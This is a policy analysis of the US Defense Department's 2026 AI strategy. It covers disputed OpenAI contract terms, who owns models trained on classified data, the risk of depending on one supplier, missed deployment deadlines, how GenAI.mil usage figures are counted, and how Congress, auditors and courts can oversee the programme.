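OpenAI and the Department say that the document containing the request for a model that rarely refuses was a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and asked for more time to investigate.

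A separate paper shows that on 6 February OpenAI and the government signed an amendment with the same version number, P00003. That doesn't disprove OpenAI's account, because a draft and a final text can carry the same number. The Department could settle this by releasing the signed clause.

### Who would own a model trained on government data?

The defence official cited by O'Donnell said the Department would keep ownership of its data, which leaves open who would own or control the trained weights. The Intercept's reporting on the contracts describes no clause on that question, though the heavy redactions could hide one. No public clause specifically permits or forbids a company to train on classified data.

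The Department's standard purchasing rules suggest how a contract might handle ownership. A contractor usually keeps ownership of the software it develops, and the government gets a licence. If the government paid for all the development, it can use and share the software freely. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower. If both paid, the government can generally share the software with other contractors, but at first only for government work.

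The standard rules are hard to apply to a tuned frontier model because the company paid for the original weights, perhaps at enormous cost, while the Department would provide the secret data and probably pay for the last stage of training. It also isn't obvious whether weights count as software, technical data or something the rules don't cover. In prototype agreements like those of 2025, the two sides can usually negotiate their own terms, so the standard rules may not apply.

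Suppose OpenAI tunes a model to recognise missile launchers, and the Department later wants Google to maintain it. OpenAI would not want a rival to have the model's weights, which are among its most valuable trade secrets. If the Department had no right to share them, it would have to keep paying OpenAI or start again with a Google model.

An adapter could make the bargain easier, because OpenAI could keep its original model while the Department owned the adapter's extra weights. But the Department would also need a licence to keep running that exact version of the original model for as long as it wanted to use the adapter. If the licence expired after two years, the adapter would be of very little use to the Department.

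#### What could a company reuse?

Secrecy rules would presumably keep the trained weights on classified systems, but it is much harder to stop a company from reusing what its engineers learn. They might discover that a model reads radar images better if it trains on easy ones first. They could then use the same method in a commercial product for mapping floods. That reuse could be harmless, and the chance to do it might be one reason the company agreed to the work. But a more specific lesson, such as which type of submarine the model kept confusing with another, could be secret.

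The 2025 agreements allow the Department to brief companies on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies", so the Department expected what companies learned in these briefings to influence their products. That wording is weak support for reusing what companies learn from training on secret data, because careless reuse could reveal much more. A training contract should state which methods the company may reuse elsewhere and who checks them first.

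### Do several suppliers make the Department less dependent?

Michael told Vincent that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. Michael led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the replacements favourably, and he gave no test results. His general point is still sound, because a customer with three working models can compare them, bargain over price and keep working if one supplier withdraws.

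The Department can't assume that AI companies' current enthusiasm for military work will last as long as its weapons do, because suppliers sometimes withdraw. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) recounts that Google developed software to identify objects in drone footage under Project Maven, and that the work caused tension between its staff and its managers. Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract, but in 2025 it dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance. OpenAI banned military uses until 2024.

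Even with several suppliers, the Department still depends on private companies. Few firms can build a frontier model, and Anthropic's 18 months of vetting suggest that a newcomer could not quickly join classified work. If all the suppliers raised their prices or reached the same limit on what their models could do, switching between them wouldn't help. All four 2025 contracts also include advising the Department on its strategy, so the conflict of interest that Khlaaf described would remain whichever company won the most business.

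Training models on classified data gives the Department more to protect with each supplier it adds. If it trained a separate model for each of three compartments, it would have three sets of weights to guard with one supplier and nine with three. Three teams of company engineers might also need access to secrets. It therefore makes sense to use many suppliers for ordinary models, where adding one exposes few secrets, and only one or two for training on classified data. The contracts for that training would need to let the Department keep running the last approved version if the supplier left.

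## How much of the strategy has been carried out, and who can check?

The Department has kept Hegseth's most visible promise, to give its staff access to commercial AI models. It has not met his 30-day rule in the cases where the dates are public. Many of the other orders require only an internal plan, a list or an appointment, which the Department has no duty to announce, so an order marked "unconfirmed" below may have been carried out.

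| Order | Due in 2026 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offer leading models to all staff | No date | Partly done. Staff have them for unclassified work, but in September the wider rollout on secret networks was still a plan |
| Deliver new models within 30 days of release | Continuous | Missed in the known cases |
| Put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts | 8 July | Partly done |
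| Demonstrate the seven Pace-Setting Projects | 9 July | Partly done. Some projects have public results |
| Data catalogues, AI integration leads, staffing plans, objectivity benchmarks | February to April | Unconfirmed |
| NSPM-11: autonomous weapons policy, rules for national security systems, computing plan, classified annex | 3 September | Unconfirmed |
| NSPM-11: faster purchasing, data and model exchanges, standard tests | 3 October | Unconfirmed |

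Of the warfighting projects, Swarm Forge has the most public evidence of progress. Troops flew drones at inflatable tanks in January, and by early June the CDAO had chosen 25 companies for its second Crucible trial (Jamison 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The Department announced Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the demonstrations were due. Testing and operational evaluation were still to come (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*), so the announcement doesn't show that the system worked. Tucker (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power of such agents and who governs them in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

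Among the office projects, GenAI.mil is widely used, which is better evidence of progress than a demonstration. Staff have also built many agents, but Hegseth wanted the Enterprise Agents project to produce a playbook for building them. Results from Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal and Project Grant are unconfirmed.

Hegseth's order on contract language covered every contract for AI services. The agreements of 1 May with eight companies, including some major suppliers, already allowed "lawful operational use", a phrase that Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, quoted in a letter to Hegseth. The Department has not shown that smaller and older contracts now include the phrase.

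The update on autonomous weapons should be the easiest of Trump's September items to check, because the existing directive is public. The data and model exchanges due in October matter more for the training plan, but they would run on closed networks, so agencies could open them without the public knowing.

### Do new models arrive within 30 days?

The clearest test so far is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GenAI.mil users got it in April, "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", a Google executive said in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Eight weeks is nearly twice Hegseth's 30-day limit. But users had already been trying the model in preview for several weeks, and if the preview lasted at least 26 days, it began within the limit.

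ChatGPT took longer to reach GenAI.mil. The Department announced it in February, and it arrived on 31 August with a version of GPT-5.4. Other federal users already had GPT-5.4 in June, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform*, so military staff waited at least two months more. By 31 August that version was already behind OpenAI's latest model, GPT-5.6, which a person familiar with the company's work told Vincent would follow "soon".

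A former defence official told Tucker that the preparation was "arduous". Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, and anticipate what people will ask. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Some of this work should be quicker for the next model from the same company, so later ChatGPT updates may take less time than the first version did.

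Google's executive credited its speed to separating government users from others with software instead of putting them in a different data centre. That advantage may not carry over to secret work. In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael said such work needs a specialised, "air-gapped" cloud, which is disconnected from outside networks. Updates to secret networks could therefore take longer than eight weeks, but the Department has not published a list of arrival dates that would show whether they do.

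### What do 1.3 million users prove?

When the Department announced its agreements on 1 May, it said that more than 1.3 million of its staff had used GenAI.mil in five months. That is about 43% of the workforce. Warren objected that the number of people using AI was the only evidence of success in the announcement.

Officials also counted users in different ways. On 23 April one cited 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop (2026), while another told Nextgov that more than 1.3 million people were actively using the platform. The count of discrete users could include people who logged in once in December and never came back.

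In June Michael claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", but he was probably giving the number who had ever used GenAI.mil. Eleven days later the CDAO (2026) reported that over 1.6 million people had used the platform since it opened and had entered "tens of millions of prompts". Even 100 million prompts would average only about 60 per person over six months, or ten a month.

The total number of users then barely changed over the summer. It was almost 1.7 million on 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and just over 1.7 million on 31 August (Military Times, 2026), the day the platform added ChatGPT and Grok. By 24 September, more than two million people had used the platform in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A weekly count is much better evidence of regular use than the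 total, because it leaves out people who tried the platform once and gave up. The new models may have attracted people, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

Usage can also rise because people have little choice. In a January memorandum, the Navy told commands to move to GenAI.mil by 30 April, Military Times reported, though the Department's chief data officer called the growth "organic". Hegseth wrote in December that he expected everyone to log in and use AI daily. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office. In June the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 policy documents, onto the platform, so people who only want to look up a regulation may now count as users of generative AI.

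#### Does it save time?

The Department has examples of useful work. It told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. This traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. Nextgov describes a Navy recruiting office that built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and a laboratory director who cut the time needed to draft work statements "from weeks to hours".

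These savings would be large if they were typical. But the Department chose the examples, and the published accounts don't compare the quality of the faster work with that of the earlier work. Writing an operations order in six weeks saves little time if officers then spend months correcting it. Too little training may also limit the savings. Michael said that there was a waiting list for courses and that 50,000 people had signed up, a small fraction of the 1.5 million users he cited.

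The official who told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems was much more critical. One reason was that GenAI.mil offered no API, a connection that lets other programs use a model directly.

The official's complaint about being unable to build agents is puzzling, since the Department counts hundreds of thousands of them. The official may have meant agents that can work across several systems, because an agent confined to one website can't do much with an inbox or a budget database. Or the official may have lacked access to the right tool.

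Both accounts could be true. GenAI.mil can save a lot of time compared with having no AI and still be far behind what the same person can buy for home use. Even one official's estimate is a more direct test of the strategy than a count of log-ins, because Hegseth wanted the forces to keep up with commercial AI. A fair way to make the mission measurements he ordered would be to give similar offices the same task, some with GenAI.mil and some without, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which offices used it.

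### Has training on classified data begun?

The Department's public statements show that it is preparing to train AI models on classified data, but not that training has begun. In May, Cameron Stanley testified about training on "national scale classified datasets" in data centres that the Department was still planning. DefenseScoop reported in June that the Department had requested close to $30 billion for fiscal 2027 for the AI Arsenal programme, which covers those centres and their computers. Congress has to approve such a request before the Department can spend the money.

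The request is ambitious, but its size doesn't show how much of the computing power would go to training. Michael said he needed more capacity for "more and more exquisite use cases", such as choosing the best time for a strike and simulating a weapon before anyone builds it. Models that are already trained could help with much of that, so even an approved budget line for AI Arsenal would not prove that a company was training models on classified data.

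The September reports of "military-tuned" models don't show that training on classified data had started. In Vincent's article, the tuned models that officials described using were on GenAI.mil, which can't hold secret data. A defence official told Tucker that engineers had built the military version of ChatGPT in an environment separate from the commercial model. That describes where the model runs and who can reach it, neither of which requires new training.

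Promises about GenAI.mil data are no more useful as evidence. OpenAI told Military Times that it doesn't use the data to train its "public or commercial models". That wording would still allow it to train a model made only for the military. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reported a broader promise that the data would not be used to train the company's models at all. Both promises concern unclassified data.

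The May agreements are for inference, and none of these statements confirms that a company has trained a model on classified data. Better evidence of training would be a contract to label secret images for a language model, approval of a particular site for training, or an official's account of a model already trained on such data. The Department could classify all three, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that training hasn't started.

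### Who outside the Department can find out?

On 6 July, Warren sent Hegseth ten questions and asked for answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible. She requested the full terms of all eight agreements, including any changes proposed during negotiations, and asked whether other companies got terms that Anthropic had not been offered. She also asked why the Department had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model publicly, and how the Department compares the accuracy of different companies' models.

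She had also asked about contracts in March, and in July she wrote that the Department had still given no details beyond the permission for lawful use. It is unclear whether Hegseth answered the second letter. She did not mention training on classified data in any of her ten questions, though the full contracts might show whether the companies had agreed to it.

One of her questions was whether the Department uses AI at any stage of choosing targets. The public answers are hard to reconcile. Michael said in June that people develop target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helps decide when to strike. But Central Command had reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in Iran, and two weeks after Michael spoke, the Department announced Agent Network as a tool for "targeting". He may have meant that a person always makes the final list, even if software finds some of the objects on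 it, but an outsider would need to see the procedure to know.

#### Congress

A single senator can't compel an answer, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Congress can refuse money or attach conditions to it. The majority party decides whether to use those powers. Members can also receive classified briefings, but for the most secret special access programmes, the law lets the secretary inform only the senior members of the defence committees. A few lawmakers could therefore know about classified training while their colleagues didn't.

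Congress has used the annual defence law to require some things Hegseth left out, including the AI cybersecurity policy and the model assessment team, both due in June. Whether the Department met those deadlines is unconfirmed. Lawmakers could use the next defence bill to require a yearly statement on whether companies are training models on classified data.

Michael cited the Department's reports to Congress as an example of AI's benefits. He said staff could load the papers into a model and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. Congress might get its reports sooner, but Congress relies on these reports to check on the Department, so someone who knows the programme still has to find the model's mistakes.

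The secrecy extends beyond the Pentagon. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House worked with companies on undisclosed safety measures while lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

#### Auditors and courts

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has staff with security clearances and can publish an unclassified version of a secret report. It found unfilled posts in the office for responsible AI, for example, which it could report without revealing a weapon's design. It has less access to intelligence activities, because the president can withhold some of those records.

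The Department's inspector general works inside it but also reports to Congress. By law, the secretary can stop an investigation that touches on intelligence or sensitive war plans if he considers that necessary for national security. Hegseth could therefore block an inquiry into classified training, but the inspector general would have to tell Congress within 30 days that he had done so.

Journalists and private groups can sue under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept obtained heavily redacted AI contracts that way. The law allows agencies to withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets, though a judge can inspect the withheld pages in private. Anthropic's lawsuits have also revealed a good deal about its dealings with the Department, but that kind of evidence becomes public only when a company has a dispute with its customer.

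Auditors may need more than access to documents to check the military's use of AI. Toh and Mullins argue that the military mostly rents its AI and so has limited ability to oversee the models and data behind its decisions. They point out that Palantir owns the Maven platform even though taxpayers paid for its development. If the Department can't examine a company's model properly, an auditor who reads only the Department's files will miss the same things. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise and accept the extra cost.

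### How much should stay secret?

The reasons given for blacking out the contracts, military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, can both be valid. If an opponent learned from a report that a model often misses launchers under snow, it would know when to move them. Even a list of the tasks a model performs could show an enemy which data to corrupt. Companies also have a fair claim to protect technical details that rivals could copy.

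Michael also said that GenAI.mil had guardrails and clear written policies, and he compared its risks to those of a web browser, which staff can misuse too. That argument is reasonable for drafting job descriptions, but it wouldn't justify secrecy about the rules for surveillance or targeting, where someone could lose their freedom or life because of a mistake.

Warren argued that Congress needs the exact contract language to judge what the agreements mean for national security and civil rights. Her argument is strongest for the terms of use. The Department already announces that its suppliers accept lawful use, and OpenAI has published its own account of the limits in its contract. Releasing the clauses would reveal little about military operations and would let outsiders check whether OpenAI's limits go beyond existing law.

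Test results need more care, so the Department could give cleared auditors the error rates for each weapon or region and publish only whether a system had passed its tests. It could publish whether it had met each of Hegseth's and Trump's deadlines, without revealing the contents of secret plans. It could also say whether any company had begun training on classified data, without identifying the company, the site or the data.
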